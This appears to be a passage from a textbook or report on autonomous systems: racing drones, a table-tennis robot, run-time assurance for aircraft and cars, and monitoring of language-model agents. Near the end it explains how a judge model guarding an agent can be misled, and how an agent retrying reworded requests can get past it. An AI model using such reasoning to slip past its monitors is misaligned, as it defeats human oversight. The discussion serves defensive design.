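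When sensors are unreliable, a system can keep a range of possible situations in view and give each a probability. MonoRace does this for its position with a Kalman filter, a method that combines a prediction with a new measurement according to how much each can be trusted. The filter stores a best estimate and a variance, which is the square of the typical error. MonoRace calculates the variance of a position measured by the camera as:

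R = 0.02 × d² / (c² × g)

Here d is the distance to the gate in metres, c is the number of gate corners the software has found and g is the number of gates. Four corners of one gate 4 metres away give a variance of 0.02, or a typical error of 14 centimetres. Suppose the filter's own prediction has a variance P of 0.04, or a typical error of 20 centimetres. In one dimension, the filter moves its estimate towards the measurement by this fraction of the difference:

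K = P / (P + R) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02) = ⅔

If the camera puts the drone 30 centimetres to the left of the prediction, the estimate moves 20 centimetres left. At 8 metres from the gate, R rises to 0.08 and the estimate moves only 10 centimetres.

The system then has to choose an action. A standard rule is to pick the one with the best expected result, which is the average over the possible situations, weighted by their probability:

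Expected result = sum of (probability of each situation × result of the action in it)

Suppose a racing drone is behind an opponent that has a 60 per cent chance of taking the inside of the next turn and a 40 per cent chance of swinging wide. Overtaking on the outside earns 10 points if the opponent takes the inside, but causes a crash that loses 100 points if the opponent swings wide. Staying behind earns nothing.

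Overtake: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34
Stay behind: 0

The drone should stay behind. A program that considered only the most likely situation would overtake, and would crash four times in ten.

A moment later the opponent tilts towards the inside. If opponents do this before 90 per cent of inside turns but only 10 per cent of wide ones, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of an inside turn:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

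Overtaking is now worth about 2.4 points on average, so the drone should do it. Waiting for the extra information was worthwhile if the gap is still open.

Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Exact answers quickly become too slow to calculate during a race. Three opponents with two options each at ten successive turns can produce more than a billion sequences (8¹⁰). Designers can instead work out good choices in advance and store them in a table, as they have for aircraft collision avoidance, or they can train a network. Reinforcement learning favours actions that score well on average across many simulated situations, so a well-trained network approximates the rule without calculating any probabilities.

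Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes a training method that helps a network act on partial information. A second network called the critic, used only in training, receives perfect data about the ball from the simulator and rates the playing network's choices. The playing network receives only what real sensors would provide, so it has to learn to combine their readings and anticipate the ball's path.

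MonoRace's filter tracks how uncertain its estimate of the drone's position is, but its motor network receives only the best estimate, without that uncertainty. The network therefore cannot slow the drone down when the estimate becomes unreliable, as a careful human pilot would in fog. Bahnam and colleagues list this as a weakness.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A network can crash millions of times in a simulator without damaging anything, but it also learns the simulator's mistakes. Sony's physics model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so balls that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The engineers discovered the error only when stronger opponents began to hit harder smashes. A simulator is likely to be least accurate in conditions that nobody has measured yet, which better opponents are likely to produce.

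Sony responded by using match data to correct the model and retrain the network. The Delft and Zurich teams also deliberately varied the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. Most of MonoRace's networks were trained on simulated drones whose thrust, drag and other properties differed by up to 40 or 50 per cent from the measured values. A network that can fly all those drones is more likely to fly the real one. During MonoRace's fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the model by more than 30 per cent, yet the drone stayed under control.

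The simulator predicted MonoRace's finishing times well but its crash rate poorly, because it did not accurately represent the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. A simulated safety record is therefore limited evidence of real safety, since a drone can fly safely thousands of times in simulation and still crash in reality because of a fault the simulator left out.

Some differences arise after training. MonoRace's camera sits on a flexible mount, and crashes and repairs changed its angle. The team flew a lap with one of its safer networks, then used software to adjust the assumed camera angles until the gates appeared at their mapped positions. In tests, this recovered the angles to within about one degree without external measuring equipment.

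### Other actors who react

A gust of wind does not change its behaviour because a drone is nearby, but another racer does. Geles and colleagues compared ways of preparing for this in 64,000 simulated races between four drones:

| Training method | Average lap | Result in races |
|---|---:|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Crashed in most races |
| Together with three other learners | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes, but unreliable against unfamiliar opponents |
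| Against earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the distance on average |
| Against earlier versions of itself and varied opponents | 4.96 s | Highest completion rate |

Drones trained alone all took the same fast line. When four copies of one such network raced each other, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85 per cent. Drones that learned together settled on different lines and rarely hit their training partners. But a network from such a group completed only about 60 per cent of the distance when it raced copies of itself, because it had learned to work with particular partners rather than to avoid collisions in general.

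The most successful training method drew three-quarters of the opponents from the network's own past versions and the rest from a fixed set of 20 others. Some of these had trained alone and ignored any drone in their way. The network lost points for collisions and for flying very close to another drone, and gained a few for its position in the race. Its laps were 0.03 seconds, or about 0.6 per cent, slower than those of a network trained alone.

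The drones trained alone nevertheless won more often than any others, because those that survived were the fastest. If only winning matters, the less safe network may be the better choice. The choice between more safety and more wins therefore belongs in the mission specification.

The best method's networks, trained in races of four drones, completed about 90 per cent of the distance when four copies raced each other, but only 56 per cent when eight did. The operating conditions should therefore include the number of other drones nearby.

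### Layering

Many decisions have parts that need different amounts of time, so engineers often split the system into layers, with a small, fast controller that reacts within milliseconds and a slower planner that sets the controller's goals.

On the search drone, for example, a language model could read a message from the rescue team and decide which footpath to search next. If that takes 2 seconds, a motor network running 500 times a second sends 1,000 commands in that time, and the drone travels 30 metres at 15 metres per second. The language model is useful for choosing a footpath but far too slow to avoid a tree. The Air Force planning tools, which take seconds, would also fit only in the slower layer.

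This arrangement works only if each goal is still safe when the next one arrives. The fast layer can keep following a goal like "Search the eastern path at a height of 40 metres for the next minute", but "Turn left now" may be wrong after 2 seconds. Each goal should therefore have an expiry time and a default, such as hovering, in case the planner fails. The fast layer also needs a way to report that it cannot reach the goal.

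Ace has a simple version of this design. According to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, an upper layer selects a type of shot, and a control network running 1,000 times a second carries it out. The version of Ace that played in 2026 chose among nine shots: left, middle or right, each with topspin, backspin or no set spin. The upper layer samples from them, partly to make Ace harder to predict. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the learning went into striking the ball, and that tactics and strategy still have room to improve.

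MonoRace has even less to plan, because it starts with a map of the gates and the order in which to pass them. None of the three machines uses a language model to set its goals, so their results are good evidence for fast control but little help in judging whether a slow planner would give a fast controller sensible goals.

### MonoRace against three world champions

MonoRace competed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, banned external positioning systems and did not let the teams measure the track precisely. The Delft drone won a time trial, and the best autonomous drones then raced the best human pilots in a knockout tournament over two laps and 11 gates.

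The Delft drone, MonoRace, beat three human world champions in a row. Its best time in the tournament was 16.59 seconds, while the fastest recorded for a human pilot was 19.14. But the official results list no finishing time for the human in any of those three races, and none for either side in the final. The tournament is therefore better evidence that the drone could win under race conditions than of how much faster it was. Two other teams' drones lost to human pilots in the quarter-finals, so the result can't be generalized to all autonomous drones.

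The fastest MonoRace networks were less reliable. The most dependable took about 23 seconds to finish the course and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4 per cent). Most of the failures came from development or hardware problems. The network that won the time trial finished in about 17 seconds and succeeded in five of seven flights.

MonoRace was fast enough to beat a champion, but it cannot detect other drones. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it took an early lead, caught up with slower drones and flew into one of them. A human pilot would have seen the collision coming. The crash left MonoRace in third place.

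### Ace against elite and professional players

In table tennis, the ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second, and its flight between two players often lasts less than a quarter of a second. Sony gives Ace's total delay as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. Perceiving the ball takes 10.2 milliseconds of Ace's total.

A player who did nothing for the first 230 milliseconds of a 250-millisecond flight would have 20 milliseconds left to move and swing. People can therefore play at this level only by anticipating the ball's path, for example from how an opponent moves. Ace has about 230 milliseconds left to move, so it can rely much more on the ball's actual path.

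Ace's sensors also give it a different view of the game from that of a human player, who has two eyes on one side of the table. Nine conventional cameras outside the robot measure the ball's position 200 times a second, and three event-based sensors, which record only changes in brightness, measure its spin. Ace's speed therefore comes partly from equipment installed around the court, and the arm could not play in an ordinary sports hall without it.

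In the matches that Sony published in *Nature*, played in April 2025 with licensed umpires, Ace won three of five against elite players and lost both against professionals, taking one game. Nature Asia's *Table tennis robot aces it* (2026) reports that the elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. Ace's tenfold advantage in reaction time was not enough to beat the professionals. Stone says that Ace did not yet hit as hard or with as much spin as they did.

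The team then gave Ace a larger network, stronger motors and better physics models. They added a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive, and cut ball detection time to 8.5 milliseconds. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace won matches against seven of eight players with current or past world rankings. Mukai and colleagues count eight wins against nine players, probably because one player faced Ace in two separate sessions.

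Sony concludes that Ace consistently outperforms professionals, but the results vary:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Shiomi, two sessions | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
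| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

With outside umpires present, Ace won every match against the two women but no more than half of its matches against either man. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the team event, estimated after losing that Ace could rank among the top ten women but only around 50th among men.

The matches were also short, best of three games, and Sony chose players who had never faced Ace before. Hirano said she could not read its intentions or unsettle it as she would a person. Opponents who had weeks to study Ace might find weaknesses, and Mukai and colleagues accept that adaptable top players could be difficult for it. The results support the claim that Ace can beat many professionals at a first meeting, but not that it would keep winning over a season.

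### The Zurich drones against a champion

Geles and colleagues also flew their drones against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss champion, over three laps of a 75-metre course. All the drones had the same hardware. The percentages give the average share of the race that each pilot completed before crashing or finishing:

| Type of race | Races | Autonomous drones | Schaepper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
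| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

An autonomous drone won every race. Schaepper came second once, in a race against three drones, after two of them collided with each other. One drone also touched Schaepper's in mid-air during the one-on-one races.

Nine races against one person are a small sample, and the conditions favoured the networks. Forty-two cameras tracked every drone up to 400 times a second, so the networks received the position and speed of all their opponents, including those behind them. Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera.

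The start may also explain part of the difference. The autonomous drones began from a hover, after a random delay that imitated human reaction time, while Schaepper preferred to take off from a stand to avoid having to hold his drone still. In solo time trials, his best first lap was 1.09 seconds slower than the network's and his best finishing time was 1.04 seconds slower, so almost all of the gap arose in the first lap. With a flying start, his best lap took 5.19 seconds and the network's took 5.10.

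Schaepper said falling behind early forces a pilot to take risks to catch up. The researchers see his crashes as evidence that people fly more dangerously under competitive pressure, whereas their networks keep the same safety margin. That may be right, but the networks were usually in front, so they had less need to take risks. A fairer test would start some races with Schaepper ahead and give both sides only a camera view.

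The drones are not yet "superhuman", as the paper's title claims, by the definition used here, because they and the human pilots did not race under comparable conditions. MonoRace met a stricter standard on sensing, since it flew with one camera and no outside help. However, it raced only one human at a time and could not have avoided a group. No system in these studies has raced safely against several opponents using only onboard sensors.

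### What these arenas lack

In all three sports the goal is clear. A drone has either passed through the gate or missed it, and an umpire decides who won the point. But a team sending out a search drone has to decide how much battery a better view of one footpath is worth, and may change its mind during the flight.

These systems also operate away from bystanders. Early opponents of Sony's robot wore helmets, pads and glasses until it had passed its safety certification, and the rules still forbid players to enter its side of the court. The racing drones flew in halls where a crash usually damaged only the drone. Their success rate of 88 per cent, with 5 failures in 43 flights, is respectable for racing but too low for flying above a festival crowd.

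Opponents in sport deceive each other only within the rules, for example by disguising the spin on a serve. Nobody pointed a laser at MonoRace's camera or set up a false gate. An attacker in war or on a computer network would try such things, because corrupting a system's measurements may be easier than outpacing the system.

Rare events are the hardest problem to fix with more training. The networks could learn about the gates, walls, balls and opponents in their simulators, but no child ever ran onto the course, and training doesn't reward a network for handling something that never appears. Even a harmless change can be a problem. MonoRace recognises gates by their rectangular shape, whereas a human pilot could fly through a round one at the first attempt.

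## Enforcing the limits while the system runs

Testing before release, like training in a simulator, can miss rare events. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists other reasons such tests fall short: conditions change after release, sensors misread the surroundings, and components affect one another in unforeseen ways. Engineers therefore add a simpler, separate program that checks the controller's commands while the system runs and overrides any that would break a limit. This method, called run-time assurance, can enforce the bounds in an action envelope even when the controller's commands exceed them, provided the assumptions behind the method hold.

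### A fast controller, a monitor and a backup

A common form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, a capable but unverified controller works alongside a simple backup that engineers can verify. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which the system repeats many times a second:

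1. The main controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the system by the next check.
3. If the system would still be safe there, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise the monitor discards the command and uses the backup's, which might be to brake, hover or level the wings.

The monitor and the backup must be trustworthy, but the main controller can be almost anything, including a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex. Engineers can also replace the controller without repeating the proof.

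Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. If the backup fails in one of every 10,000 interventions, a main controller that needs it once a year would cause one failure every 10,000 years on average, while one that needs it 100 times a day would cause between three and four failures a year.

The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it takes over as soon as the system is safe, it may send the system straight toward the same limit again. The designer can instead keep the backup in control until the system meets a stated condition, such as a complete stop.

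### Acting while the backup can still succeed

A monitor that waits for the system to break a limit acts too late. Take a car that is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with a backup that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 40 metres. If the switch to the backup takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow:

Takeover distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)
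= 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 m

If the monitor switches at 45 metres, the car has not yet hit anything, but it will hit the wall at about 25 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between the states that break no rule now and the smaller "safe set" of states from which the system can keep following the rules. The monitor has to keep the car inside the safe set.

The takeover distance grows quickly with speed. At 30 metres per second it is 105 metres, more than twice the distance at 20 metres per second. The threshold should also allow for the time between the monitor's checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second may travel 2 metres past the 50-metre mark before the next check, so the threshold should be 52 metres.

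A car can end an emergency manoeuvre by stopping, but an aeroplane in flight cannot. Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending with a manoeuvre that the vehicle can repeat safely, such as circling for an aeroplane or staying in a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Even these manoeuvres end when the fuel runs out, so the designer also has to plan what happens next.

A short formula defines the car's whole safe set, but more complicated machines need another method. The simplified model of an F-16 fighter used in one set of flight tests has eight variables, including altitude, roll angle and heading. Dividing each into 50 values gives about 39 trillion combinations (50⁸), too many to check one by one. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and check whether it would break a limit. This needs much less computing, but the prediction becomes less accurate further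 into the future.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield removes unsafe actions from the main controller's choices but leaves the decision with the controller, unlike switching to a backup. Suppose the search drone can fly for six more minutes before reaching its battery reserve, and home is five minutes away. Flying outward for another minute would not immediately break a rule, but the drone would then be six minutes from home with five minutes left before it reaches the reserve. The shield removes "fly outward" and lets the planner choose among the remaining actions, such as searching a path on the way back.

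To build a shield, designers can mark every state that breaks a rule, then remove every action that could lead to a marked state. If this leaves a state with no permitted actions, they mark it as well and repeat the process. Shields suit systems with a manageable number of distinct choices. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers also use them during reinforcement learning to keep a network from trying dangerous actions on real equipment.

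Steering and braking can vary continuously, so a designer may prefer to adjust a command than to forbid it. A control barrier function measures the system's safety margin, and a filter uses it to change each command as little as safety requires. The standard condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

| Symbol | Meaning | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| h | Safety margin: positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge | Distance to the wall minus braking distance |
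| dh/dt | How fast the margin changes under the proposed command | Depends on speed and acceleration |
| α (alpha) | A positive number, chosen by the engineer, that limits how fast the margin may shrink | 0.5 per second |

The formula allows the margin to shrink quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but does not allow it to shrink at the edge, where h is zero. Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues explain, shows that under suitable mathematical conditions this requirement at the edge is enough to keep the system inside the safe set. The rest of the formula makes the system approach the edge gradually.

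Leaving out the switching delay, the car's margin is h = d − v²/2b, where d is its distance from the wall, v its speed and b its maximum braking. Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

a ≤ b × (αh/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---:|---:|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | 5 m/s² |
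| 80 m | 40 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared when the car is 60 metres away, the filter increases the braking to 2.5. If the controller already brakes at 3, the filter changes nothing. When a system has several controls, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one. A higher α makes the filter intervene later. With α at 2 per second, the car could hold its speed until it was 50 metres from the wall, but it would then have to brake harder.

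*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes two drawbacks of intervening gradually with a barrier filter: the filter can "chatter", rapidly switching between commands, and its repeated optimisation takes computing time. The paper recommends Simplex for systems with small computers and little time. It also proposes its own Simplex method, which may bias the recommendation, but the reasoning is sound for a machine like the racing drone, which has to send a command every two milliseconds. A barrier filter is a better choice where sudden full braking would itself be dangerous or would interrupt useful work too often.

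### A system that takes control from the pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. His instructor told him three times over the radio to recover, and a voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude, but he could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

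Auto GCAS monitors the aircraft's path and the terrain below it. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). The prediction has to allow for the height the aircraft will lose during that recovery. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft descended at an average of more than 900 feet per second. At that rate, it would lose more than 450 feet with each half-second of delay.

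A system that acted too early would also interfere with fighter pilots, who fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues include freedom from nuisance activations among the properties of run-time assurance. Their general rule is to intervene only near the edge of the safe set and otherwise leave the pilot's commands unaltered. To prevent ground collisions, the system therefore waits until the aircraft has little more height than it needs to recover. A conscious pilot has usually pulled up by then, so the system can protect an unconscious one without having to detect that he has passed out.

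Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system. A conscious pilot can therefore stop a false activation, but also a correct one.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those crashes. The saves are stronger evidence than the estimate because they happened in real flights, although someone had to judge in each case that the pilot would not have recovered without the system.

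Before the Air Force installed the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560 (3/1,670, a standard estimate at 95 per cent confidence). That limit is useful for a system that acts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash, but it would be far too weak for one that intervened on every flight.

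### Collision advice computed in advance

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots about other aircraft and recommends a climb, a descent or another change in vertical speed. Unlike Auto GCAS, it only advises, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. The long-established version, TCAS, uses a large set of hand-written rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a recent revision had taken nearly six years despite containing only a few changes.

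The newer system, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table that a computer calculates before any flight. Its developers supply a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including the uncertainty in both. They also assign costs to bad outcomes, with a cost for a near collision and others for issuing an alert or reversing earlier advice. The computer then works backwards through possible encounters and calculates:

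Expected cost of an action = its cost now + sum of (probability of each next situation × lowest expected cost from there)

The table records the results for each situation. During a flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft once a second. It represents its uncertainty with a set of possible situations, each with a weight, and uses them to look up the best advice.

A small example with invented penalties shows why the table can reduce unnecessary alerts. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 5. If the chance of a near collision without an alert is 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty for not alerting is 10. If an alert cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty for alerting is 5 + 1 = 6, so the system should alert. But if the chance without an alert is only 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty for not alerting is 2,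 which is less than the 5 for the alert alone, so the system should not alert. It can still do so a second later if the danger grows.

Holland and colleagues compared TCAS and ACAS X in millions of simulated encounters. They counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For every 1,000 near collisions without any system, there were about 36 with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X, a reduction of 59 per cent. A safety layer can also create accidents. ACAS X's own advice caused more than half of its 15 near collisions, though this was roughly half the number that TCAS's advice caused.

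In simulations of more than 100,000 recorded encounters, ACAS X also issued fewer alerts than TCAS. The paper gives the reduction as 59 per cent in its summary and 50 per cent in one passage. Much of the reduction came from encounters in which aircraft passed with a normal vertical separation of 500 feet. In one such head-on case, TCAS always issued an alert, while ACAS X issued none.

The first version of the table performed much worse. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second reversal infinite. As with the search drone's reward, the computer had found the best solution for the penalties it was given, and people had to inspect the resulting behaviour to find out that the penalties were wrong.

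A later European study, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), found a smaller safety gain. It tested ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, on encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. Safety improved over TCAS by 16 to 24 per cent when pilots followed the advice, and by about 47 per cent when one of the two pilots did not. Alerts recommending a manoeuvre fell by about 60 per cent. The smaller gain does not contradict the 2013 result, because this study used European traffic and a later version of the software, but it shows how much a simulated safety figure depends on the traffic in the simulation.

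EUROCONTROL also found that TCAS was slightly safer than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa recommended a manoeuvre in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. The remaining encounters all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from the missing alerts. EUROCONTROL nevertheless recommended monitoring the system in service and telling pilots that it would give no advice in some very close encounters.

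The European Union (2025) now accepts either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS on large turbine-powered aeroplanes. ACAS X also has a variant for unmanned aircraft, but as of April 2025 it was not approved for operations in European airspace, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has tested neural-network pilots in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and fly under the control of experimental software. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team went from installing the first of these pilots to flying them against a human-piloted F-16 in less than a year. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

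The Air Current reports that the aircraft's main safety layer, a set of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits and stayed the same when the Air Force added machine learning. Keeping safety separate from performance let the team change the machine-learned pilots often, in some cases within a day, without redesigning the safety trips each time.

The AI pilots had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but the simulator had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team added structural limits before the live flights. Some of the simulated victories may therefore have involved turns that would have broken a real aircraft.

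The magazine reports that human safety pilots were on board during the preparatory flights and never had to take control from the software. Breaking Defense, citing a DARPA video, reports that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often the learned pilots approached a limit, because a flight without a human takeover may still include automatic interventions. The human pilots would also have been a weak last defence at the closest range, because an aircraft flying at 1,200 miles per hour covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

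In September 2024 the X-62A tested a newer safety layer called Guardrails, this time with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails continuously simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

Command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command
λ = e^(−βh)

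Here h is the smallest margin, or zero if that margin is negative, and β sets how close to a limit the system begins to intervene. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control; as the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes full control. Unlike most barrier filters, Guardrails needs no optimisation at each step.

Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and outside a restricted area, even when the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary. It returned control when the pilot turned away.

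The aircraft exceeded one limit. Guardrails capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the measured load went a fraction of a g higher because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the pilot less control could reduce the bouncing, but the researchers had prioritized keeping the pilot's authority. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the lower limit. During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on its pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

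Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these flights, so the results do not show how it would handle a trained neural network. A network sends commands faster than a person and might end up constantly pushing against a limit. Still, the pilot's deliberate attacks tested the safety layer harder than ordinary flying would have.

### How the safety layer can fail

The proof behind a safety layer applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared and the backup takes over 50 metres from the wall, the car will hit the wall at about 32 km/h. Assuming the weaker braking everywhere would prevent this, but the backup would then take over at 60 metres even on a dry road.

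A faulty sensor can have the same effect even if the model is perfect. If the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 5 metres, the monitor switches at a true distance of 45 metres, and the car crashes at 25 km/h. A second copy of the same sensor and software may not help, because both copies can produce the same error. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. For example, a radar could check a camera's measurements, though a small drone may not be able to carry both.

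Sometimes no safe action is left. If a lorry drops its load 30 metres in front of the car, the backup cannot stop in time however quickly the monitor reacts. Several limits can also combine to rule out every manoeuvre. In one Guardrails test, the aircraft banked at about 75 degrees to avoid a restricted area. Holding its altitude at that angle takes about 3.9 g (1 / cos 75°), just under the 4 g limit. If it had needed to turn slightly more tightly, it would have had to exceed the load limit, lose height or enter the restricted area. The safety layer therefore needs a ranking of its limits, as a planner does.

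Frequent interventions cause a different kind of failure, because people stop trusting the system. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts in the American data occurred during normal operations. This is hard to avoid when dangers are rare. If a real emergency happens once in 10,000 hours and a false activation once in 100 hours, about 99 per cent of activations are false. Operators may then switch the system off or override it out of habit, even in a real emergency.

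Other limits cannot be computed at all. No sensor measures whether the festival crowd feels threatened, so the safety layer can enforce only substitutes, such as limits on distance, noise and speed. For software, the difficulty is partly mathematical, because no checking program can determine correctly, for every possible program, whether running it will have a particular effect.

### Checking a language-model agent before it acts

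A language-model agent usually acts by asking other software to do something, such as open a file, send a message or run a command. A monitor can hold each request and check it before the software carries it out. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to a system of learned agents in this way. A rules engine decides whether to use the agents' output or a verified tool, such as a program that calculates trajectories or avoids other aircraft.

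Fixed permissions are easy to check because the information needed is in the request or in a simple record. Suppose a hospital's agent asks to send a file to an outside address. Ordinary software can check whether the address is on an approved list, whether the agent may open the file's folder and how many messages the agent has sent in the past hour. These checks take far less time than the language model needs to write the request, and the agent cannot change their results by arguing.

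The meaning of the request is harder to check. An email reading "Go ahead as we discussed" might confirm a lunch or authorise a dangerous change to a patient's treatment. Deleting a folder is harmless if it holds temporary files but disastrous if it holds the only copy of the hospital's records. Actions that are allowed separately can also be harmful together. For example, the agent may be allowed to read patient records and to email suppliers, but it must not email the records to a supplier. A fixed rule could block all outside messages after the agent has opened a patient's file, but it would also block many legitimate ones.

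Predicting consequences is harder still. The car's monitor relies on an equation that links speed and braking to distance, but no comparable equation predicts how a doctor will respond to an email or what will happen if a script changes a setting on 2,000 computers. The backup is also less certain to be safe. Refusing a request often is, but it can do harm if the agent was about to warn a ward about a failed pump.

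*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a high-level command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Most safety filters for vehicles check only for immediate dangers such as collisions. This monitor could reject an instruction that was safe for the next ten seconds but made the mission impossible. The check is possible because a map and a budget define success, and an office agent's work rarely has an equivalent.

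A hospital could use a second language model to judge the meaning of each request, but that model would not be the simple, trusted monitor that Simplex requires. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the second model. Even if the second model catches 95 per cent of harmful requests, an agent that tries ten different versions has about a 40 per cent chance of getting one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the model's errors are independent. If it also wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless requests, and the agent makes 10,000 harmless requests a day, someone will have to review 100 a day.

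The hospital can reduce the number of requests a person must review by giving the agent only narrow tools, such as "book an appointment", so that fixed rules can decide most requests. For the rest, the reviewer needs to see the actual message, its recipients and its attachments, because the agent's summary may leave out something important.

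## Choosing which decisions people keep

Sending an agent's doubtful requests to a person makes a hospital safer only if that person has time to consider them and can tell good requests from bad ones. Otherwise, requiring approval delays good actions without stopping the bad ones. Designers therefore have to work out which kinds of decisions a person would improve and when to involve that person.

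### A method for assigning decisions

A designer can choose among four arrangements: approval, veto, prior authorisation and later review. A person who approves decisions is in the loop, and one who can veto them is on the loop. Prior authorisation and later review are both jobs of a person over the loop, but they are listed separately because some decisions need only one of them.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, assign authority by risk. AI decides routine, low-risk matters by itself, makes proposals under human supervision where the risk is moderate, and only supports a human decision where the risk is high. That is a sensible starting point, but it fails for an airbag, which is a high-risk device that cannot wait for anyone. Time has to come first, so a designer can ask these questions in order:

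1. Can a competent but slow reviewer understand the case and answer in the time left for approval? If not, the choice is between prior authorisation and not giving the system the action at all.
2. Does the right answer depend on values or circumstances that nobody can write down in advance, such as whether a soldier is surrendering? If so, a person should approve the action. If there is also no time for that, the designer should narrow the action until it no longer needs such a judgement, or leave it out.
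3. Would a mistake do little harm, and could someone undo it before the harm became permanent? If so, later review is enough.
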